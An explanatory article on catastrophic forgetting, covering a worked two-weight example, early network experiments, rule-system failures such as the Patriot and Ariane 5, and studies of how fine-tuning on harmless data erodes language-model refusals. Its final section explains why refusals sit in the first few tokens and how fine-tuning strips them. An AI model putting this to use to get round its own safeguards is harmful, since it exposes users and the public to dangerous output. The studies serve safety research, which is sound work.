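# Does a learning system lose earlier behaviour when it is retrained for a new task?

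## Why training for a new task can overwrite an old one

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. A training program gives it examples, or rewards some of its outputs and not others, and adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the results are good enough. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, work this way, and so does much of the software that looks for tumours on medical scans. Organisations usually take a system that already works and train it further for their own purpose, rather than training one from scratch. This is called retraining, or fine-tuning when the aim is to fit a general model to a narrower use.

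Further training can damage a system's existing skills, such as arithmetic, or its constraints, which are limits it should keep whatever its task. Examples of constraints are a language model's refusal to help build a bomb and a weapon's holding fire on a protected target. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. According to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning typically uses a narrower range of text than the original training did, and it can impair abilities the model acquired from the wider range.

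A learning system often loses earlier behaviour when it is retrained for a new task, but the loss ranges from nothing to nearly everything, and whoever does the retraining has a good deal of control over it. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a language model of about seven billion weights to use software tools, and compared two settings of the same training method. One setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on tests of the model's earlier abilities. An engineer who looked only at the new-task score would have picked the other setting, gaining about one point on the new task but losing about nine on the earlier abilities. To catch this, the engineer would also need to measure retention, which is how much of the earlier behaviour remains when the same tests are run before and after retraining.

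### What a training step does

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each intermediate result feeds into the next. In the standard design, everything the network does uses one shared set of weights, with none set aside for refusals.

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is. The loss is zero when the output on an example is exactly right and grows as the output moves away from the desired one. A common choice is half the square of the error, where the error is the desired output minus the actual one. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if a given weight increased slightly, and the gradient is the list of these rates for all the weights. In one gradient step, the training program changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets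 the size of the step. Fine-tuning consists of many such steps on new examples.

The loss is calculated only from the examples in the current training data. If those examples contain nothing about the old behaviour, damage to it does not increase the loss. An update that ruins the old behaviour therefore produces the same loss as one that preserves it, provided both do equally well on the new examples.

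### One example in full

Two weights are enough to see the whole thing happen. Take a model that receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs

w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

with weights (1, −1). The old constraint is that the model must output 0 on the input a = (1, 1). It does: 1 − 1 = 0. Now a new task arrives, which requires an output of 2 on the input b = (1, 0). The model currently outputs 1 there, so the error is 1.

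With half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step adds learning rate × error × input to the weights. At a learning rate of 1, the step adds 1 × 1 × (1, 0), so the weights become (2, −1). The output on b is now 2, as required, but the output on a is 2 − 1 = 1, which breaks the constraint even though no training example involved it.

The size of the damage follows from a short formula. Since the step added a multiple of b to the weights, the output on a moves by the same multiple of the overlap between a and b:

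change on a = learning rate × error on b × (a · b)

The last term is the dot product, which you get by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Here it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the calculated change is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which matches the actual change.

If the dot product of two inputs is zero, training on one does not change the output on the other. For example, suppose the new task uses c = (1, −1), whose dot product with a is 1 − 1 = 0. With the weights again starting at (1, −1), the output on c is 2, and the task requires 3. One step at learning rate 0.5 changes the weights to (1.5, −1.5), which raises the output on c to 3. The output on a is still 0, and would stay there however long training on c continued.

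Overlap can also help. If the output on a had been too low to begin with, the step on b would have corrected part of the error without any training on a. This is how a learning system generalises, meaning that it gets inputs right that it never trained on. The same term in the formula produces both generalisation and interference.

The weights (2, −2) output 0 on a and 2 on b, so the model could have met both demands. Training did not reach those weights because every step on b adds a multiple of (1, 0), which changes only the first weight. It ends instead at (2, −1), the closest point to the start that gives the correct output on b. A smaller learning rate would not have helped, because at 0.1 the model needs dozens of steps instead of one and arrives at the same place. A linear model trained to the end on the current task reaches the nearest weights that solve it, whatever those weights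 do to earlier tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) build a theory on this property in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*

Training on the old task again does help. The table continues the example by training on a and b in turn, with a learning rate of 0.5 for a and 1 for b. The rate for a is lower because its entries are larger, so a full step would overshoot.

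| Last trained on | Weights | Output on a (should be 0) | Output on b (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| b | (2, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| a | (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| b | (2, −1.5) | 0.5 | 2 |
| a | (1.75, −1.75) | 0 | 1.75 |
| b | (2, −1.75) | 0.25 | 2 |

Each return to b harms a half as much as the one before, and the weights approach (2, −2). Evron and colleagues illustrate the general case with a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car, which is trained in one country until it works well there, then moved to the next, and may later return. They show that if the sequence of tasks is unrestricted, some sequences cause the worst possible forgetting. If the same tasks keep recurring, in a cycle or at random, forgetting must shrink towards zero. For random order, with the data scaled to a standard size, the expected forgetting after k rounds is at most d/k, where d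 is the number of weights. All of this assumes that a single setting of the weights solves every task.

They also find that after a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar, not highly similar. The damage depends on the dot product of the two inputs multiplied by the error on the second task. Inputs at right angles have a dot product of zero, so there is no damage. Inputs that point in nearly the same direction have a large dot product, but the weights that solved the first task already nearly solve the second, so the error is small. The vectors a and b above are at 45 degrees, which is the worst angle for two tasks of one input each. When training alternates repeatedly between the tasks, nearly aligned tasks take the longest to resolve. Each round halves the remaining error at 45 degrees but removes only about 3 per cent of it at 10 degrees.

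Similar inputs leave little error to correct only if they call for similar outputs. In the theory, a limit on the size of the weights guarantees this. But the condition can fail for constraints on behaviour, because a dangerous request and a harmless one can differ by a couple of words and still need opposite answers. The inputs then overlap heavily, and training has a large error to correct.

Finally, a model can have too few weights to do both tasks. Suppose the model has one weight instead of two, so that it outputs w × x. The old constraint, output 0 on input 1, requires w = 0. The new task, output 2 on input 2, requires w = 1. No training order or learning rate can produce a weight that meets both requirements. Large networks usually have far more spare capacity than this, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that limited capacity puts a lower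 limit on forgetting in small language models too.

### From two weights to billions

A real network is not a sum of two products, but a close relative of the formula survives. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, splits the effect that one training example has on the network's output for another input into a prediction gap, a similarity and a normalisation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, uses the version for language models. For a step of training on input x with desired answer y, the change in the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another input x′ is

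−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y), plus a remainder of order η²

Here η is the learning rate. G is the prediction gap, which takes the place of the error. The minus sign is needed because G points from the desired answer to the actual one. A accounts for the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so raising one lowers others. K is the similarity, which takes the place of the dot product. It is calculated by multiplying the output's sensitivity to each weight on x by its sensitivity to the same weight on x′, then adding up the products. In the two-weight model, the sensitivity to each weight is the matching entry of the input, so K reduces to a · b.

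Two inputs are similar in this sense if they depend on the same weights, whether or not they look alike to a reader. Training on customer-service transcripts that have nothing to do with weapons or drugs can still change weights that refusals depend on, and inspecting the transcripts will not rule that out.

The other difference from the small example is that K changes as the weights change. In a linear model the dot product of a and b stays the same throughout training, but in a deep network each step slightly alters the sensitivities that determine the effect of the next step. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how much this matters over a full training run, using language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They chose 64 facts to protect and tracked a margin for each, defined as the log-probability of the right answer minus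 that of the most likely wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten once its margin falls below zero. They then measured how each margin responded to small changes in the weights and used those responses to predict the effect of new changes.

The formula's predictions were excellent for small changes in the weights, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but they failed to forecast forgetting, which happens farther from the starting point. Su and Zhang registered five forecasts of forgetting in advance, and all five were wrong on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than the largest change on which they had checked the method.

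A more cautious calculation, which allows for the drift in sensitivities, gave upper limits on the chance of forgetting that held in all 112 test conditions. It covers only facts whose sensitivities drift by less than the fact's distance from being forgotten. The formula explains why interference happens and what would reduce it, but it does not replace testing the retrained system.

### The first demonstrations

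Psychologists encountered this problem before engineers had much reason to care about it. In the 1980s, many psychologists hoped that neural networks would serve as models of human memory. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported an experiment with simple addition, which *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes in detail. They first trained a small network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2) and kept testing it on the ones.

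Within five rounds of training on the twos, the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20. After ten rounds it was 1 per cent, and by round 15 the network could not answer any of the old problems. This is the same kind of interference as in the two-weight example, but with many weights and 17 sums in each set. Two of the sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even belong to both sets.

The early studies used strict scoring. As French explains, they counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its original target, so a network could score zero while still retaining much of what it had learned. Even so, performance did collapse, and a user of the network would have received wrong sums.

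McCloskey and Cohen then compared the network with people. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. They gradually forgot the first list as they practised the second. After the amount of practice that left people remembering about half of the first list, the network retained almost none of it. The network learned both lists without trouble when their examples were mixed together, so the loss was caused by the order of training, not a lack of capacity.

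Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently reached a similar result with another task. Multilayer networks were trained on items one after another, then tested on which items they had seen. They rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also did not get steadily better at distinguishing studied items from unfamiliar ones as they learned more. Ratcliff tried several design changes, including a network that started with some memories already in place and one that received extra information about context, but none solved both problems.

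McCloskey and Cohen also tried to prevent the forgetting by varying the size of the network, freezing some of the weights, training the old list for longer and changing the learning rate, but none of these worked. Joshi and colleagues, however, got large differences in retention mainly by lowering the learning rate, together with the number of examples per step. A plausible reason for the difference is that the 1989 network started with random weights and had been trained only on its first list, whereas a modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone fine-tunes it. French cites early work by McRae and Hetherington that is consistent with this. They found that in a domain with a lot of internal regularity, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference afterwards, because the new examples largely resembled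 what it had already learned.

Size and pretraining alone do not eliminate the effect, however. Marek and colleagues trained a language model with two million weights on four small tasks, one after another, including adding numbers and sorting their digits. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. The model retained all four tasks when the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier ones that it had generated itself before each new round of training. Language models with hundreds of times as many weights also forgot under plain fine-tuning, though far less completely.

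### Stability and plasticity

The general difficulty is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is the ability to learn from new input, and stability is the ability to retain what was learned from earlier input. French describes the problem as designing a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it, and regards catastrophic forgetting as the extreme form of this problem. It is easy to build a system at either extreme. For example, a network with a learning rate of zero retains everything it has learned but cannot learn anything new.

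Many of the early remedies worked by reducing overlap. If each input activates only a few units of the network, and different inputs activate different units, then the dot products between them are close to zero and new training barely changes old answers. French, who devised one of these methods, also reports that such networks were worse at generalising to new examples and at telling inputs apart. One would expect this from the formula, because the term through which training on b can damage the answer to a is also the term through which it can improve that answer. A method that shrinks this term for all inputs therefore reduces both effects.

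Marek and colleagues doubt that the two aims must conflict. In their view, the trade-off depends on whether the training objective includes some signal about the old behaviour and whether the model has spare capacity. The two-weight example supports this view. At (2, −2) the model has learned the new task completely without losing any old behaviour, and training found that point as soon as *a* came back into the rotation. With only one weight, no training data can remove the conflict. For a large network, the practical difficulty is more often that nobody has listed the old behaviours worth keeping, so the training data cannot be chosen to preserve them.

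This arithmetic does not apply to a fixed-rule system, whose behaviour people write as explicit instructions and which changes only when someone edits them. If a drone's control software has a rule against flying above 120 metres, a programmer can add fifty rules for a new delivery route without changing that one, and anyone can open the file and check. Fixed-rule systems do fail when their task changes, sometimes badly, even though the old rules are still in the file. A lookup table is the extreme case, because it keeps every old entry but has no answer for anything that is not in it.

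## What fixed-rule systems keep when their task changes

Anyone about to retrain a system should first list its constraints and note whether people wrote each one as an instruction or the system learned it in training. Many systems have both kinds. The drone with the 120-metre rule, for example, may also use a neural network to recognise obstacles. Retraining the network cannot change that rule, but it can make the network worse at spotting power lines.

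Most entries on the list can be classified by asking whether a programmer could remove the constraint by editing a file, without any training. If so, the constraint is a written rule. A language model's refusal to help build a bomb is not a written rule, because no line of code contains it.

Some constraints depend on both written rules and learned weights. "Do not fire on ambulances" may be a single line of code, but the program often relies on an image classifier with learned weights to identify ambulances. If the classifier labels half of all ambulances as trucks after it is retrained for desert scenes, the rule is unchanged but no longer protects those ambulances. The instructions that a company places at the start of every chatbot conversation have the same weakness. People wrote them and can edit them, but whether the model follows them depends on its weights.

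### What a written rule guarantees

Until someone edits it, a fixed-rule system gives the same output for the same input, provided that "input" includes everything the program reads, such as stored settings and its own clock. Reviewers can also inspect any edit before anyone uses the new version, because standard tools list every line that differs between two versions of a program. If the rules have a simple form, software can work out how they interact. This is well studied in firewalls, which accept or block network traffic by applying the first matching rule in a list. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, built a tool that compares the rules and reports conflicts between them. Bringhenti, Bussa and colleagues (2024), in *Atomizing Firewall Policies for Anomaly Analysis and Resolution*, divide all possible traffic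 into classes that do not overlap, then look for any class that two rules treat differently. Their program took 27 seconds to find the conflicts and redundancies in a list of 90 rules, and 0.57 seconds to remove all of them from a different list of 132 rules.

Retraining a large neural network may change billions of weights by a tiny amount each. A reviewer cannot inspect any of these changes and tell what it will do, as they could with a changed rule in a fixed-rule system.

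These advantages concern the text of the rules and how the program applies them, but they do not guarantee that the system will behave acceptably in a new task.

### A rule that stays in the file and stops applying

Take an air-defence gun whose control program, like a firewall, applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the object is unconfirmed, hold fire.
2. If the object is confirmed as hostile, engage.

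If neither rule applies, the gun does not fire. Later the army wants the same gun to stop rockets, which arrive too quickly for anyone to confirm what they are. A programmer adds a rule at the top of the list, "if the object is fast and inbound, engage", and does not change the old rules.

| Object | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, unconfirmed | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Slow, confirmed hostile | Engage | Engage |
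| Fast and inbound, confirmed hostile | Engage | Engage |
| Fast and inbound, unconfirmed | Hold fire | Engage |
| Fast and inbound, confirmed friendly | Hold fire | Engage |

The programmer intended the change in the fourth row, at least for rockets, but probably didn't expect the result in the last row, where the gun will now fire on a friendly jet returning to base. An inspector who checked the program would find the hold-fire rule still there, unchanged. The program would also pass a test with a slow, unconfirmed object.

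Al-Shaer and colleagues call this kind of partial overlap a correlation, and their tool flags it as a warning. They reserve the term shadowing for a rule that never takes effect because a single earlier rule matches everything it would match, and they class that as a critical error. *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), also about firewalls, counts a rule as shadowed even if it takes several earlier rules together to cover all its cases. This could easily happen to the gun if another programmer added, just below the rocket rule, "if the object is slow or not inbound, ask the operator". The two new rules would together cover every object, so the hold-fire rule could never apply again, although neither new rule would have disabled it completely on its own.

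Some rule systems do not choose rules by their position in a list. R1, a program from around 1980 that worked out how to assemble customers' computer orders, used a language that checked every rule on each cycle and then picked one that fitted. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, explains how it often chose. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and more, the language picked the rule with more facts, on the assumption that it was specialised for the situation. In such a system, a programmer could add "if the object is unconfirmed, fast and inbound, engage" at the bottom of the file, and it would still override the general hold-fire rule.

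Software can find such conflicts, but a person has to decide which rule takes priority. The program by Bringhenti and colleagues lets an administrator set a general policy, such as blocking whenever two rules disagree. The equivalent for the gun would be to hold fire whenever its rules disagree, which would protect the friendly jet but make the gun useless against unconfirmed rockets.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

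A rule can also keep working as before and be wrong for the new use. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to the way the system's computer converted the time.

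Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2. They expected it to run for only a few hours in one place before moving on to avoid detection. The Army later adapted it for short-range ballistic missiles, but before the Gulf War had never used it against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. During the war, batteries generally stayed in permanent positions, and some ran for days.

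After the radar picks up an object, the computer calculates a range gate, the area of sky where the object should appear next, and filters out everything outside it. The calculation uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time always came out slightly short. GAO's figures put the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, and the effect grew in proportion to both running time and speed:

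shift of the range gate = target speed × loss per tick × number of ticks

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks and the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds short. GAO gives the shift as 687 metres, which implies a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives for a Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. For an aircraft at Mach 2 after four hours, the same formula gives about 9 metres. The calculation had the same flaw in both cases, but the error was too small to matter in the original job.

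On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud hit Dhahran, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system loses its target when the shift reaches 50 per cent, which at that rate would take about 20 hours. Army officials did not work this out, because they assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released a software correction on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day.

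GAO's investigators could examine the machine instructions that caused the error, and programmers could correct the calculation without retraining anything. But the safe limit on running time followed from an assumption about how people would use the system, and that assumption was no longer true. The limit appeared in neither the code nor the instructions to users.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that software reused from its predecessor, Ariane 4, caused the failure.

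The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its routines aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a late pause in the countdown would not force the crew to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. The Ariane programme had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The board presumed that people were reluctant to change software that worked well.

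The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow in such conversions and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. On Ariane 4 the value never got near the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds into the sequence.

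The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. Its designers were planning for random hardware faults, where a backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same flight and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. A backup protects against a broken part but not against a mistaken assumption that both copies share. Two copies of the same neural network would have this problem too.

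The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the unit, so nobody tested it on that trajectory. In 1992 they also decided to use simulated units in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the real ones already fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the software on the flight data and reproduced the chain of events that led to the shutdown. The software still gave the same output for the same input, so testing it on Ariane 5's trajectory before launch would have exposed the fault.

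The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it received, and checking each against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also recommended including trajectory data in the specifications and tests. This is good advice for repurposing any fixed-rule system, though following it takes work even when the code is short. The source code did not include the reasons for leaving the three variables unprotected, so a reviewer could have read every line without learning what the engineers had assumed about Ariane 4's flight path.

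### When there are thousands of rules

The rule-based system R1 shows that written rules can survive a change of task well but become hard to manage. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using R1 regularly in January 1980. DEC's customers could choose from hundreds of components, and R1 checked each order, added any missing parts and produced diagrams for assembling the machine. DEC called the production version XCON.

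R1 grew from about 250 rules in its April 1979 prototype to about 850 by December 1980. McDermott, who led the development, reports that major additions required almost no change to the existing rules. When DEC asked for a version that could follow special instructions from large customers, the developers added about 100 rules that changed the facts the old rules worked on and then let those rules run. If an order had no special instructions, R1 configured it just as before.

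R1's rules for completing orders were correct but did not suit the factory. R1 added the missing components to every incomplete order, which had been one of the main reasons for building it. Factory staff, however, built what they could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not use R1's diagrams to assemble these orders, which were about a fifth of the total. The developers solved this in less than a month of one person's work by having R1 configure such orders a second time without the components that lacked necessary parts.

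Testing on a small sample had also made R1 look more reliable than it was. Before DEC adopted it, six experts checked its work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at DEC expected it soon to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly. But from May to the end of 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Only about two-fifths of those reports were due to wrong or missing configuration rules. The rest were due to wrong component data, input mistakes or confusion by the person reporting. Even so, the formal test had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and new ones kept appearing in real use.

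Keeping the rules up to date became a serious burden as their number grew. Polit (1984), who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 and Beyond* that the company's staff needed about a year and a lot of outside help before they could take over maintenance. At that point the program had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, as such programs were called. Some of the early difficulty arose because nobody in the maintenance group knew the programming language when they started.

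But the problem persisted despite experience. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. They describe its performance as satisfactory but say that it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built a similar system at AT&T, blame the combination of many rules and frequent changes in DEC's products.

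One reason is that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. With 250 rules there are 31,125 pairs that might conflict, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most of those pairs never compete, because R1's developers grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. Adding rules one at a time also leaves unnecessary ones in the system. When McDermott's group rewrote R1 in 1980, they eliminated about 150 rules just by removing redundancy, replacing special cases with general rules, and simplifying the strategy.

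XCON is only one system, and it had to keep up with a product range that changed unusually often. Its published record is mainly about the cost and difficulty of making changes, rather than the loss of old abilities after an edit. McCloskey and Cohen found a different problem in their addition network, which lost its old sums although nobody had chosen to change them.

### Between written rules and weights

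Some systems don't fit neatly into either the fixed-rule or the learning category. Changing one entry in a lookup table leaves all the others unchanged, even if a program calculated the whole table from data. In the terms of the two-weight example, different inputs have no overlap, so there can be no interference between them and no generalisation from one to another.

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer. People can write one by hand, but a training program can also choose the questions from data. Suppose a hospital has a tree that recommends drug doses, and one of its questions is whether the patient is under 16. The hospital then grows a new tree using only records from an adult clinic. Every patient in those records would give the same answer to that question, so the program leaves it out, and the new tree recommends adult doses for children. The tree has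 lost its old behaviour, as a neural network might, but anyone who compares the two trees can see that the question is missing. If the hospital instead extends one branch of the old tree, patients who do not reach that branch get the same answers as before.

| System | What changes when the task changes | How to find the change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The lines that someone edits, and the effect of any rules they override | Compare versions line by line, search for conflicts, and test under the new conditions | An old rule stops applying, or still applies after its assumptions have become false |
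| Lookup table | The entries that someone edits | Compare the entries | The table has no answer for a new input |
| Decision tree grown from data | Possibly every question if a program regrows it, or one branch if a program extends it | Read and compare the trees | A question disappears because the new data gave no reason to ask it |
| Neural network | Possibly every weight, and any behaviour that depends on those weights | Run the same tests before and after retraining | An old behaviour weakens or disappears while the new-task score improves |

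## Estimating the risk: how often refusals survive retraining

Researchers have measured refusal before and after retraining more often than any other constraint. Their results range from almost no change to models that give harmful answers to more than half of the test requests. These results can't be combined into a general failure rate, because the researchers mostly chose small, openly available models and scored the answers in different ways. But they give some idea of which retraining jobs are risky.

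### The first warning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, a free model from Meta with about seven billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune on the company's servers. They wrote 330 harmful requests to test the models, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

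After one training pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions with answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, raised the rates to 12.1 and 23.9 per cent respectively. Training Llama-2 to answer questions about pictures raised its rate from 0 to 18.8 per cent.

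The Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings, so careless engineering does not explain why refusals weakened. Higher learning rates and fewer examples per step generally weakened them further. In both models, and with both text datasets, refusals weakened most for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful may have conflicted with refusing. The second explanation is plausible because nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca pairs an instruction with an answer that carries it out.

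### Why refusals might be easy to lose

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer much as it was. The arithmetic shows why that would be fragile:

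probability of a harmful answer = probability of a harmful opening × probability of the rest, given that opening

Suppose that before refusal training these two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, so the model gives the harmful answer 45 per cent of the time. Refusal training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. The model now gives the harmful answer 0.09 per cent of the time and looks very safe. If retraining on office emails then raises the first probability to 0.2, the rate rises to 18 per cent. Had refusal training also cut the second probability to 0.01, the same rise in the first would have brought the rate to only 0.2 per cent.

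Several of their measurements fit this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama-2 without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a few words can produce most of the visible effect of refusal training. The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the two versions, which is how far their output probabilities differ, at each token of harmful answers. It was largest in the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

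They trace this to the training material. People who write example refusals do not write answers that start to help and then stop. When training instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful text later in the answer for training to penalise.

The best evidence that this matters for retraining comes from an experiment with SAMSum, a set of messenger conversations with summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning on it raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. When the researchers limited how far training could shift the first five tokens in particular, the rate rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were nearly as good.

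However, the same ordinary fine-tuning barely changed Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a Google model of similar size, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent. Gemma's refusals were just as formulaic as Llama-2's, with 96.7 per cent of them opening "I am unable", and its refusal training was also concentrated in the first tokens. Refusals that depend on their opening words therefore do not necessarily disappear. The rate of harmful answers also varied with the new task. Llama-2's reached 15.4 per cent after training on database queries but only 3.3 per cent after training on school mathematics.

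Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from how developers train refusals, and that they can change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with one that trains in stages. In three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the standard method's effect has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. The staged models were also better at resisting attempts to get past the opening refusal, but this does not test whether refusals survive months of retraining on new data.

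*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model can detect harmful content without refusing to produce it. When the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted partway through an answer, the network's internal activity at the marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly as the answer grew longer. Activity at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still have the internal information it needs to refuse.

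### When the new data resembles the safety data

The two-weight example in the first section suggests that retraining does more damage when the new inputs overlap with the old ones but require different outputs. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Companies rarely publish the data they use to train refusals, so the researchers built their own chat models from Llama-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They trained each on a general conversation dataset and up to 7,700 examples of refusing harmful requests.

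The researchers then used a model's internal representations to rank the refusal examples by similarity to the planned new task. They trained some models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, some on the least similar, and some on a random selection. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on harmless data, either Alpaca or SAMSum, and used a moderation model to count the unsafe answers.

The 7-billion-weight model trained on the full refusal set gave 3.33 per cent unsafe answers at first and 32.33 per cent after retraining on Alpaca. Models trained on 5,000 refusal examples started at about 7 per cent. After Alpaca, the rate was 44.67 per cent for the model with the most similar examples and 39.67 per cent for the one with the least similar. The largest such gap on harmless data without extra protection was 10.33 points, between 80.33 and 70.00 per cent, in the 13-billion-weight models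 retrained on SAMSum.

That largest gap probably overstates the effect, because the 13-billion-weight models already differed in how often they gave unsafe answers before the new training. Averaged over the tasks in the study, the rate was 16.67 per cent for models with the most similar refusal data and 10.33 per cent for those with the least similar. The results for random selections also did not always fall between the other two. In one comparison, the random set led to 56.33 per cent unsafe answers, while the most similar set led to 48.33 per cent.

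The amount of refusal training made a clearer difference. The 7-billion-weight models with 1,000 refusal examples ended at 45 to 56 per cent after Alpaca. A model of the same size with no refusal examples ended at 55 per cent, so in the worst of these cases the harmless training had removed all the measured benefit of the refusal training. Similarity does seem to have an effect, but a modest one compared with the total loss, which exceeded 30 points in every 5,000-example model that trained on Alpaca.

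Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could keep several versions of a model and give each customer the one whose refusal data least resembles the customer's fine-tuning data. An organisation that downloads somebody else's model usually can't choose a version this way, because it can't see the refusal data.

### Newer models, and judges that misread them

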